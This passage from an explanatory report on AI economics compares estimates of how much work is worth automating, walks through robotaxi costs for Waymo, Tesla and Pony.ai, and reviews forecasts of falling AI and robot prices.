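The main support for this comes from psychology experiments in which the time people took to choose rose in proportion to the entropy of the choice. But a real inspector with a shortlist of two categories still has to pick up the part and look at it, and may want to check whether the AI wrongly ruled out the other six. The formula probably overstates the savings for tasks like this, especially where the review costs described earlier are high.

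Firms automate only part of a job because the cost of accuracy rises. The table uses invented prices for three systems and leaves out running costs. Each total is the cost of the system plus the cost of the remaining labor, in millions of dollars over five years.

| Labor cost without AI | Replaces 80% of labor, costs $4M | Replaces 90%, costs $5.5M | Replaces 100%, costs $10M | Cheapest choice |
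|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3M | $4.6M | $5.8M | $10M | No AI |
| $6M | $5.2M | $6.1M | $10M | 80% |
| $20M | $8M | $7.5M | $10M | 90% |
| $60M | $16M | $11.5M | $10M | 100% |

Each level of automation is worth buying only above a certain labor cost. The first system, which replaces 80 percent of the labor it works on, is worth buying once that labor costs $5 million. Upgrading to 90 percent is worthwhile once that cost reaches $15 million, and full automation once it reaches $45 million. Replacing the last 10 percent of the labor costs more than replacing the first 80 percent.

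Li and colleagues find that if each firm automates on its own, it is worthwhile to automate 10.8 percent of the labor that computer vision could replace, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The share would rise to 96.7 percent if one service supplied each industry group, and to 99.6 percent if one supplied the whole economy. In the whole-economy case, full automation would account for 95.8 points.

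Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run result, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build systems alone. With shared systems, people would mostly keep the parts of a task that don't depend on sight, and some unusually difficult visual work. Zoologists, for example, spend about 13 percent of their time on vision tasks, including telling apart some 260 kinds of animals. With systems shared across an industry group, AI would replace less than half of that work, but nearly all of the vision work of airport security screeners, which involves far fewer categories.

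### Why 11 percent and 23 percent are different measures

The two studies count automation differently, so the lower figure in the newer one doesn't mean that automation became less worthwhile between 2024 and 2026. For example, a firm might pay workers $100,000 a year for a task, including $60,000 for visual work. If a system can profitably replace 80 percent of the visual work, the 2026 study counts $48,000 as automated, out of a possible $60,000. The 2024 study counts either the whole $100,000 or nothing, depending on whether full automation is worthwhile.

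The two studies also set different standards. The older one requires a system to match the worst worker an employer would still consider qualified, while the newer one requires it to match a typical worker before it counts as full automation. The higher standard makes full automation more expensive.

The newer study's cost estimates are higher too. Li and colleagues adjusted engineering costs for rising pay, to $2.14 million for building and $295,000 a year for maintenance. They also assume six rounds of retraining a year instead of one, and a separate model for each part of a task. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 checks, from the oil to the washer fluid.

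The 2.4 percent for full automation is more comparable to the 23 percent, but the two studies still differ in their standards, costs and definitions of visual work, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a trend.

### What general-purpose models change

Both studies estimate the cost of systems trained for a particular task. General-purpose models can now do many tasks without that training. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested such models on tasks presented as an image with written instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview got 78 percent right at an average cost of 3 cents a task, and the paper concludes that cost is already a negligible barrier to high-quality automation.

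That is true of the computing, but 78 percent accuracy would be too low for many jobs. The workers surveyed in 2023 required 92 percent on average, though for different tasks. The 3 cents also doesn't cover getting the image to the model or acting on the answer.

The five-person bakery shows how much these other costs matter. Suppose the model is accurate enough and the bakery makes 60,000 checks a year at 3 cents each, or $1,800 a year. If photographing the ingredients takes half as long as checking them by eye, the bakery saves about $7,200 a year in labor, or $5,400 after paying for the computing. Over five years, that is worth about $24,500 today. The bakery could not afford a system at $2.87 million, but it can now afford some kind of system. However, $24,500 would pay for only about six weeks of an engineer at the study's lower rate of $16,666 a month, and it also has to cover five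 years of upkeep.

The 2024 estimate of 23 percent is an even poorer guide to language work. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 translators did nearly 1,400 tasks with AI help, and the computing for all the tasks cost less than a dollar in total. The paper argues that the 23 percent reflects fixed costs of computer vision, such as cameras, that language models don't have.

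The argument works for a translator who pastes text into a chatbot, since there is almost nothing to install. It is weaker for an insurer that wants a model to read claims, look up policies and issue payments. Most of the fixed cost in the 2024 study was for engineers rather than cameras, and the insurer needs engineers too. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to adapt to new uses more easily than vision models, but thought many firms would still have to train them on specialized information.

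Thompson and Martin Fleming, a co-author of the study, call this the "last mile" problem in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. In one of the group's case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photos of broken ones. The researchers doubted that a general model would ever have enough pictures of one firm's parts. A current model might manage without extra training if the firm supplied catalog photos with each request, but someone would still have to organize the catalog, connect the model to the ordering system and deal with wrong matches.

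### The 23 percent in Acemoglu's forecast

The 2024 estimate also matters because Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, an influential forecast of AI's effect on the US economy. In the two-limit model described earlier, it measures how much of the work that AI can do falls within the cost limit. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

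*productivity gain = share of the economy exposed to AI × share of that worth automating × average cost saving × labor's share of the cost*

With Acemoglu's figures, the productivity gain is 20 percent × 23 percent × 27 percent × 53.5 percent, or about 0.66 percent over ten years. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

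The 23 percent figure is a questionable choice for the ten-year forecast. It covers only computer vision, while much of the work exposed to AI involves language. It also describes what was worth automating at the costs of the time, and in Svanberg and colleagues' simulations the share rises as costs fall. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* describes the figure as the share that could be profitable within ten years, but they didn't estimate that.

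If nothing else changes, Acemoglu's forecast rises in proportion to the share of exposed work that is worth automating. If that share were 50 percent instead of 23 percent, the ten-year gain would be 1.4 percent. If all exposed work were worth automating, the gain would be 2.9 percent, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year. So if the 23 percent figure is outdated, the forecast could be more than four times too low, but correcting that figure alone would not lead to a forecast of an economic boom.

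More optimistic forecasts change the other inputs too. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 50 percent for the share worth automating. They also triple the exposed share and assume larger savings, which brings the gain to 6.8 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* drops the 23 percent and gets 6.95 percent. Including it would cut that result to 1.6 percent.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a related input, the share of cases in which AI is in use. This share is 20, 40 or 60 percent in its three scenarios, and the resulting productivity gains by 2030 are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, respectively. The most cautious scenario is close to Acemoglu's assumption, although it reaches a similar gain in six years instead of ten.

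Raising the share while leaving the average saving at 27 percent can also exaggerate the gain. A task that has just become worth automating saves almost nothing, because the AI costs nearly as much as the worker. Adding many such tasks lowers the average saving. But if the share rises because AI gets cheaper, the tasks that firms have already automated save more, which pushes the average back up. A good forecast would calculate the share and the average saving from the same costs.

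Even an accurate share would show only what firms could profitably automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appeared small. This could be because integration is still too expensive for most firms, or because many have yet to adopt systems that would already save them money.

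## Costing a physical system: robotaxis and lidar

Robotaxi (self-driving taxi) operators incur much of their cost again for each vehicle they add. A vision system built for one bakery can serve another fairly cheaply, but a second robotaxi needs its own car, sensors and computer, and more people to clean and charge it. Sensors used to be the standard reason to expect robotaxis to stay too expensive, and lidar was the most expensive sensor.

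### What lidar does and what it costs

Lidar measures distance with light. It sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection:

*distance = speed of light × time until the reflection returns ÷ 2*

A lidar pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something about 30 meters away. Many thousands of pulses a second, sent in different directions, give a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. It also measures distance directly, while camera-based software has to infer it from flat images.

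The spinning lidars on the roofs of early self-driving cars are usually said to have cost about $75,000 each. Jiufeng (2026), in *A Car With No Steering Wheel*, reports that the Chinese makers Hesai and RoboSense now sell lidars for driver-assistance systems at prices in the thousands of yuan. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 1,000 yuan is about $150. These lidars usually cover only part of the view, while the roof units covered every direction, so a robotaxi needs several.

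Even so, lidar is now a small part of the cost of a ride. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the company's 3,000 robotaxis were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. Each vehicle therefore averaged about 190 miles a day, including miles without a passenger, and would drive nearly 350,000 miles if it lasted five years. Over that distance, four lidars at $1,000 each would cost about one cent a mile, compared with 22 cents for a single $75,000 lidar.

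### Waymo's sixth generation and the $20,000 figure

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, calls its self-driving equipment and software the Waymo Driver. The fifth generation, fitted to Jaguar I-PACE cars, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, or 42 percent fewer sensors. The first vehicle to use it is the Ojai, a van made by the Chinese company Zeekr. The figure of 13 cameras comes from Waymo, which also describes the new camera count as less than half the old one. That rules out the 16 cameras that Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*.

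The cost is much less clear. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* puts the new Driver at less than $20,000 on top of the vehicle, a reduction of more than 50 percent, without naming a source. newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* attributes the figure to Waymo, but Waymo's two announcements of the system contain no dollar figure. Waymo promises a "significantly reduced cost" in the first and is no more specific in the second.

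The 50 percent figure may come from an older claim. Waymo (2020) wrote that its fifth-generation sensors cost half as much as its fourth-generation sensors, and an earlier Electrek article attributed the reduction to the fifth generation, not the sixth.

Morgan Stanley analysts have a much higher estimate of about $85,000 for the sixth-generation equipment, according to Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*. Adding the van, which costs around $38,000, brings an Ojai to roughly $125,000. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports both the $125,000 and the $20,000, but these figures are inconsistent, because the van, a $20,000 Driver and an import tariff of up to $20,000 add up to at most $78,000. The $20,000 might cover only the sensors, with the computer and installation accounting for the difference, but that is a guess. Most outside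 estimates are also guesses. In *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, itcanthink budgets $10,000 for the Ojai's sensors and admits that the number is "basically made up".

The difference between $20,000 and $85,000 is about 19 cents a mile over 350,000 miles. That is enough to affect Waymo's profits, but it doesn't decide whether its vehicles can compete with American drivers. Morgan Stanley puts the older Jaguar at about $200,000, and Jaguars still do most of the driving. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in service in August 2026.

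### What Tesla saves with cameras alone

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats, eight cameras, no lidar or radar, and no steering wheel or pedals. Huxiu's *Is Tesla the Savior of Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Tesla puts the manufacturing cost below $30,000. Leaving out lidar accounts for little of that low cost. The car is also cheaper to make because it is small and light, has a modest battery and doesn't need painting.

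Chinese companies are reaching similar prices with lidar. Pony.ai, one of the largest, expects its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than 230,000 yuan, or about $34,000, including the self-driving equipment, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). The company uses lidar and says its lidar cost fell by 68 percent from one generation to the next. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service, has said its current vehicle costs less than $30,000.

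Tesla saves money by leaving out lidar and radar, which can still detect an obstacle when glare, darkness or spray blinds a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues from this experience that cameras "aren't enough". Waymo has a stake in that conclusion because it has spent years developing lidar, and better software might make up for the missing sensors.

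But the saving is small compared with what a mistake would cost. Leaving four $1,000 lidars out of each of 1,000 cars saves $4 million. If a serious crash costs $2 million, two extra crashes over the life of the fleet would cancel the saving. Keeping human monitors on board for longer could cancel it too. A monitor who costs $20 an hour, in a car that averages 15 miles an hour, adds $1.33 a mile, more than 100 times the per-mile cost of the lidars. Tesla still supervised most of its robotaxi service in early 2026. By September, it was charging for rides in Cybercabs in part of Austin, but it had only 45 of them registered in Texas.

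### One vehicle's day

Pony.ai has twice reported unit break-even, meaning that a vehicle's fares cover the cost of running and replacing it. In Guangzhou, in late 2025, each of its newest robotaxis completed 23 orders a day and brought in 299 yuan after discounts and refunds, or 13 yuan an order. In Shenzhen, in February 2026, the figures were 23 orders and 338 yuan, or 14.70 yuan an order. Baidu has made a similar claim for Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025).

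Wang's *From Driverless Cars to Unmanned Operations* lists what Pony.ai counts as costs in Shenzhen: depreciation of the car and its self-driving equipment, energy, maintenance, insurance, remote operations, labor, parking and network infrastructure. The list is long because taxi drivers also charge, clean and inspect their cars, work that a robotaxi company has to pay depot staff to do.

The next table shows illustrative finances for one robotaxi, with a result close to Pony.ai's in Shenzhen. Only the fare figure comes from Pony.ai. In this example, the car costs 270,000 yuan, lasts five years, and drives 161 kilometers a day with passengers and 69 without.

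| Item | Yuan a day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 148 | 270,000 yuan over 1,825 days |
| Energy | 50 | About 0.2 yuan per kilometer, plus the computer |
| Cleaning, charging staff and parking | 50 | A guess |
| Remote assistance | 32 | 40 yuan an hour for 16 hours, shared by 20 vehicles |
| Maintenance | 30 | 0.13 yuan per kilometer |
| Insurance | 16 | 40 percent of a 15,000-yuan premium |
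| Network | 10 | A guess |
| Total cost | 336 | |
| Fares | 338 | 23 orders at 14.70 yuan |

The insurance rate comes from Pony.ai's third-quarter results (2026), which put it at about 40 percent of the premium for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. The ratio of 20 vehicles per assistant is Pony.ai's figure for Guangzhou in late 2025. The company told Huxiu that its technology now allows 30.

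With everything else unchanged, the vehicle's profit responds as follows:

| Change | Daily profit in yuan |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Vehicle costs 480,000 yuan | −113 |
| Vehicle costs 230,000 yuan | 24 |
| 13 trips a day | −110 |
| 28 trips a day | 58 |
| 3 vehicles per remote assistant | −179 |
| 30 vehicles per remote assistant | 13 |

Once a company has reached Pony.ai's position, the number of trips matters most. Twenty percent more trips add about 52 yuan a day, because most costs stay the same. A 20 percent cheaper vehicle adds 30 yuan, and 20 percent more vehicles per assistant adds 5. Ten lidars at 2,000 yuan each cost 11 yuan a day, about what one extra trip earns after energy and maintenance.

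The cost of remote assistants is decisive only when each one covers few vehicles. Going from 3 vehicles per assistant to 20 saves 181 yuan per vehicle per day. Eliminating the assistants would save only another 32 yuan, which is less than the income from three extra trips.

This makes regulation important. AutocarMax's *Driverless Taxis Start to Make Money* (2026) reports that Chinese policy requires at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. This seems to conflict with Pony.ai's figure of 20, unless the two figures count different jobs or some cities allow exceptions. If the rule applied to all the remote staff described above, the vehicle would lose more than half of what it takes in fares.

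Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. They respond to requests sent by the vehicles instead of watching them continuously. About half work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even if every agent cost $30 an hour around the clock, remote assistance would add only about 9 cents a mile.

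Empty driving adds running costs and leaves the car less time for paying passengers. If the share of empty kilometers in the illustrative account rose from 30 to 45 percent, energy and maintenance would cost 22 yuan more a day. Losing two trips would cost about another 22 yuan.

### A broker's model of three generations

The Chinese brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan has modeled the same kind of account for three generations of Baidu's Apollo Go vehicles. AutocarMax gives the figures, in yuan:

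| Generation | Vehicle price | Daily cost | Staff's share of that cost | Fare per kilometer | Daily fares | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 480,000 | 575 | 230 | 1.5 | 240 | −335 |
| Sixth | 200,000 | 294 | 77 | 1.8 | 288 | −6 |
| Seventh | 180,000 | 254 | – | 2.0 | 320 | 66 |

The daily loss shrinks by 329 yuan between the fifth and sixth generations. Cheaper staffing accounts for 153 yuan of this, lower depreciation and maintenance for 128, and higher fares for 48. Staff costs fall by two-thirds, which is consistent with each operator supervising three vehicles instead of one. In the model, staffing therefore contributes more to the improvement than the vehicle does, even though the vehicle's price fell by more than half.

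If an operator could supervise 20 vehicles, as Pony.ai reports, the sixth generation would make about 60 yuan a day instead of losing 6. That is nearly as much as the seventh generation makes in the model.

The seventh generation's profit depends on a less certain assumption, that the fare rises by a third, from 1.5 to 2 yuan per kilometer. All three rows assume the vehicle drives 160 kilometers a day with passengers. At the original fare, the seventh-generation vehicle would lose 14 yuan a day. Fares could easily fall instead, because Chinese cities already have too many drivers. Jiufeng reports that in central Chongqing, the number of cars taking orders rose by 23 percent in the year to early 2026, and each car's daily takings fell by 15 percent.

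### Compared with a human driver

Cost estimates per mile are easy to find, but they are not equally reliable. The Chinese figures below are converted from yuan per kilometer.

| Service | Cost per mile | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, United States | about $2 | Implied by Tesla's comparison |
| Waymo, older vehicles | $1.43 | Analysts' estimate |
| Waymo, newer vehicles | $0.99–1.08 | Analysts' forecast |
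| Tesla robotaxi | $0.81 | Analysts' estimate |
| Tesla Cybercab at scale | $0.20 | Company target |
| Human driver, China | $0.34 | Industry estimate |
| Robotaxi without a safety operator, China | $0.27 | Broker's estimate |
| The same, at its eventual lowest | $0.19 | Broker's forecast |

The analysts' figures are Morgan Stanley's, as reported by Webull. None of the eight figures is a measured cost. The best measurements are of activity, such as the Shenzhen transport bureau's count of 13 orders a day for the average ride-hailing car with a driver in April 2026. Waymo's mileage and staffing figures and Pony.ai's fares are self-reported.

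The $2-a-mile figure for an American driver comes from Tesla's description of its 20-cent target as a tenth of the industry average. A rough calculation supports this. A driver who costs $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour, including waiting time, costs $1.33 a mile. If the car costs another 60 cents a mile, the total is $1.93.

On these figures, Waymo's cost ratio is about 0.7. It is unclear whether its fares cover its unit costs. The Next Web cites an estimate of $350 million in yearly revenue. At four million miles a week, that is $1.68 a mile, a little above the unit cost of $1.43. But The Next Web also reports 500,000 rides a week, 100,000 more than Waymo reported in February. If mileage grew in proportion, revenue was only $1.35 a mile, which is below the unit cost.

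China's ratio is similar, at about 0.8, but over 350,000 miles a robotaxi would save only about $23,000 compared with a driver there, versus about $200,000 in the United States, so an American company can afford a much more expensive vehicle. Jiufeng describes a driver with nine years' experience who takes home a little over 200 yuan for a 12-hour day, or about $2.50 an hour. Transport officials in Kunming put the full cost of a ride-hailing car at 1.1 to 1.3 yuan per kilometer, of which 1 yuan covers the car's expenses and the platform's commission, leaving very little for the driver.

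AutocarMax overstates the saving from robotaxis in China. It calculates a saving of about 60,000 yuan per 100,000 kilometers by comparing today's human cost of 1.4 yuan per kilometer with the 0.8 yuan that robotaxis might eventually reach. Using the estimate of 1.13 yuan for a vehicle without a safety operator, the saving is 27,000 yuan.

Tesla's target of 20 cents a mile is possible only under favorable assumptions. Over 350,000 miles, a $30,000 car costs just under 9 cents a mile in depreciation. The Cybercab's laboratory range of 673 kilometers on a 47.6-kilowatt-hour battery implies less than 2 cents a mile for electricity. That leaves about 10 cents for insurance, repairs, tires and cleaning, but remote assistance at Waymo's ratio and $30 an hour would use up nearly all of that 10 cents. A broker's count cited by Huxiu put typical Cybercab fares at about $1.50 to $2 a mile in September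 2026, so prices did not yet reflect the target.

### What unit break-even leaves out

Unit economics covers revenue and cost per vehicle but not company-wide spending. Chaoyong AI's *Pony.ai: Can Robotaxi Growth Last?* (2026) notes that Pony.ai's break-even excludes head-office research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. A company also has to map a new city before it can earn fares there.

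Pony.ai's vehicles earn much less than these costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had 2,768 robotaxis, revenue of $44.6 million from all its businesses, and an operating loss of $68.7 million. Research alone cost about $60 million, according to Phoenix News' *A Former Star Tech Stock Has Lost Three-Quarters of Its Value* (2026). The net loss was $136 million, but $77 million of that came from a fall in the value of securities.

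Pony.ai's minimum viable scale as a company is therefore far above its present fleet. If every additional robotaxi earned 66 yuan a day, as in the model of Apollo Go's seventh generation, Pony.ai would need about 76,000 more to eliminate its operating loss, even if research and other overheads didn't grow. It aims to have 3,500 in total by the end of 2026. If each additional vehicle earned 200 yuan a day, it would need only about 25,000 more. This is one reason it is expanding into European cities with higher fares.

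Outsiders also can't tell whether the Shenzhen result has lasted as the fleet has grown. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue for the quarter, $17.8 million, includes both fares and vehicle sales to partners, and the company doesn't publish the split. More vehicles in the same city could mean fewer trips for each, and each daily trip lost takes 11 yuan a day off the illustrative account.

Red Star Capital's *Robotaxi Twins' Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Pony.ai's rival WeRide is also growing fast and losing money. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs, but Hawkins reports that the group of businesses that includes Waymo lost $3.6 billion on revenue of $370 million in the last quarter of 2025.

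These losses don't mean that the vehicles are too expensive to use, because past research spending, like the cost of training a language model, doesn't affect whether another car is worth adding. But a service that breaks even per vehicle can still close if investors stop paying for new research. Permits and safety rules also limit fleets, regardless of cost. Pony.ai has to apply again in each new city, and US regulators are investigating whether a car without a steering wheel meets federal standards.

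## Forecasting how fast the cost will fall: software and robots

An AI system that costs more than a person today may cost less in a few years. If its cost ratio is *R* and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the ratio after *t* years is *R ÷ f^t*. The system reaches the deployment threshold when that equals 1, so

*waiting time in years = log R ÷ log f*

An AI agent that costs 100 times as much as a person and gets ten times cheaper every year will match the person's cost in two years. A robot that costs only three times as much but gets 15 percent cheaper every year (an *f* of about 1.18) will take almost seven. The formula treats the human cost as fixed. If wages rise by 5 percent a year, the robot will take a little over five years.

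An employer can measure *R* today but has to forecast *f*.

### Two standard forecasts

The simplest forecast assumes that the cost falls by the same percentage every year:

*cost after t years = cost today × (1 − d)^t*

Here *d* is the fraction by which the cost falls each year, so *f* is *1 ÷ (1 − d)*. Researchers call this a generalized Moore's law, by analogy with the steady improvement of computer chips.

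Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for airplanes, replaces time with experience:

*cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)*

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. It equals *1 − 2^(−w)*, so a *w* of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent. At that rate, a robot that costs $50,000 when its makers have built 1,000 will cost $40,000 after 2,000 and $32,000 after 4,000.

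If the cost of a robot falls with time, as in Moore's law, a buyer can wait. But Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, so the cost falls only if somebody keeps buying robots, even while they cost more than a person.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. It fitted each law to data up to some past year and compared the forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. The results are similar because production of most technologies grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, or about 11 percent a year, and the two laws make the same forecast. The forecasts differ only when growth in production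 speeds up or slows down, which could well happen with robots.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to make the forecasts.

Even a good cost forecast can give a poor date. Nagy and colleagues used solar data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time. The central forecast drops below that around 2022. But the low end was already below it by 2020, and the high end was still more than twice as high in 2030. (The comparison is rough, since the coal figure is a wholesale cost and the solar figure leaves out storage.)

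A forecast of the deployment threshold should be a range of dates with probabilities. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that errors in Moore's-law forecasts follow a common pattern across many technologies, so a forecaster can estimate the chance that one technology will outperform another. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) developed a method for making probabilistic forecasts with Wright's law.

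AI has a much shorter record than these technologies. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of data, while the best price series for AI cover two or three years.

### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied old token prices from archived web pages by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. That figure covers only models that were better or cheaper than everything before them, and the price fell more slowly across all models.

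Gundlach and colleagues also estimate why prices fell. Competition already keeps open-weight prices near the running cost, so they attribute the fall in those prices to better technology, and the extra fall among other models to shrinking profit margins. They then remove the part due to cheaper chips and attribute the rest to better algorithms, including better training data and more efficient model designs. The competition row below follows from their other figures.

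| Cause of the yearly fall | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Competition can't keep lowering prices at this rate, because profit margins can only shrink so far. Without competition's effect, the price of using AI for mathematics would fall 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold.

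The estimates are also imprecise. The 90 percent interval for science runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. The central estimate for software engineering is 4.7-fold, but it comes from 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

Epoch AI had published much faster rates of price decline in 2025, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost 12 cents and did better than GPT-4 on the same science questions, a 310-fold fall in price in 21 months. But these are prices per token, so they don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

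Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges these problems and estimates, very roughly, that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year. In its main example, scoring about 27 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

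In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks with AI was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from a study by Emberson and Roodman that tracks this cost since 2023 across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

### A much slower estimate

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give 29 to 59 percent. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, reports similar rates for whole classes of models, with prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models (47 percent a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (36 percent a year).

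Zhu's index covers the whole market, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model at each level of performance. An employer needs only one model that is good enough, so the price of the cheapest such model is usually the right guide to the deployment threshold. But this difference in coverage explains only part of the gap between the estimates. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median in capability, and it fell by just 37 percent a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57 percent a year.

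Another likely reason is that an ability gets cheaper fastest when it is new. The first model to reach a level of performance is usually expensive, and smaller models soon match it. Several models had already passed both of Zhu's capability levels when the index began. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on the science benchmark, where the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A forecaster who measures a tenfold fall in price in an ability's first year shouldn't assume that the price will keep falling at that rate for five years.

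Zhu's results don't refute the 13-fold figure, which is for completed tasks. Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's frontier data and are too limited to show whether that cost fell.

Prices also fall unevenly over time. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. Existing models' prices fell by only 7 percent a year, so a company mostly has to switch models to get the lower price. Each switch adds a cost, because somebody has to test the new model on the company's work.

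Epoch AI gives two reasons why the fall in cost might slow. A model probably needs some minimum size to work well as a general agent, and small models trained to imitate large ones are often less reliable on unfamiliar work.

### Why the best model can get more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while prices for a given ability fall, because the best model changes. For example, the price of each ability could fall to a fifth of its previous level every year, while each year's best model costs six times as much per task as the last one did when it was new.

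| Year | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | – | – |
| 1 | $0.20 | $6 | – |
| 2 | $0.04 | $1.20 | $36 |

The price of each ability falls as you read down its column, while the price of the best model rises from $1 to $6 to $36. New models cost more because they are larger and reason for longer. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

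If a person charges $5 for a task that needs ability B, AI crosses the threshold early in the second year, and the $36 price of ability C is irrelevant. A company that always needs the best model, perhaps because its competitors have it, will pay more every year.

This also means that progress is slower for buyers on a fixed budget. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress was about half as fast on the science benchmark, but only 15 to 19 percent slower on mathematics and software engineering.

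### Robot prices

Robot prices are harder to track because the machines differ so much. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a price of around $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. Leasing a Digit for five years costs about $535,000 on the terms described at the start. Digit does paid warehouse work and its price may include support, so the difference doesn't show that humanoids have become 40 times cheaper.

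Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have brought prices more than 90 percent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, to about $1,600 for a basic model. Simpler machines and thinner profit margins probably account for some of the difference, so it doesn't give a reliable learning rate either.

Average prices of industrial arms can mislead in the same way. At the Japanese prices given earlier, a welding robot costs about $18,000 and an assembly robot about $13,000. If assembly robots rose from 20 to 80 percent of sales, with welding robots making up the rest, the average price would fall from $17,000 to $14,000 even though no robot had become cheaper.

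Production data are better, and Wright's law can turn them into a rough forecast. The table uses Denain and Rivière's estimates and assumes that the learning rate is 20 percent and that cumulative production grows as fast as yearly production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every | Implied yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 36% |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 23% |
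| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 8% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 42 months | 6% |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 3% |

At this learning rate, cutting a robot's cost to a third takes about five doublings of cumulative production, or a 30-fold increase. If the humanoid trend also held in earlier years, manufacturers had built about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so they would need to bring the total to about 650,000. They would reach that total in mid-2028 if production kept doubling every six months, but only in late 2035 if it doubled every two years. For robot arms, the same cost reduction would take 40 years.

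Denain and Rivière consider the trend in humanoid robots unreliable because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Further growth depends on customers who save money by using the robots. The first could be warehouses that pay high wages or run day and night. Their orders would then lower the price for others.

### Why bodies get cheaper more slowly

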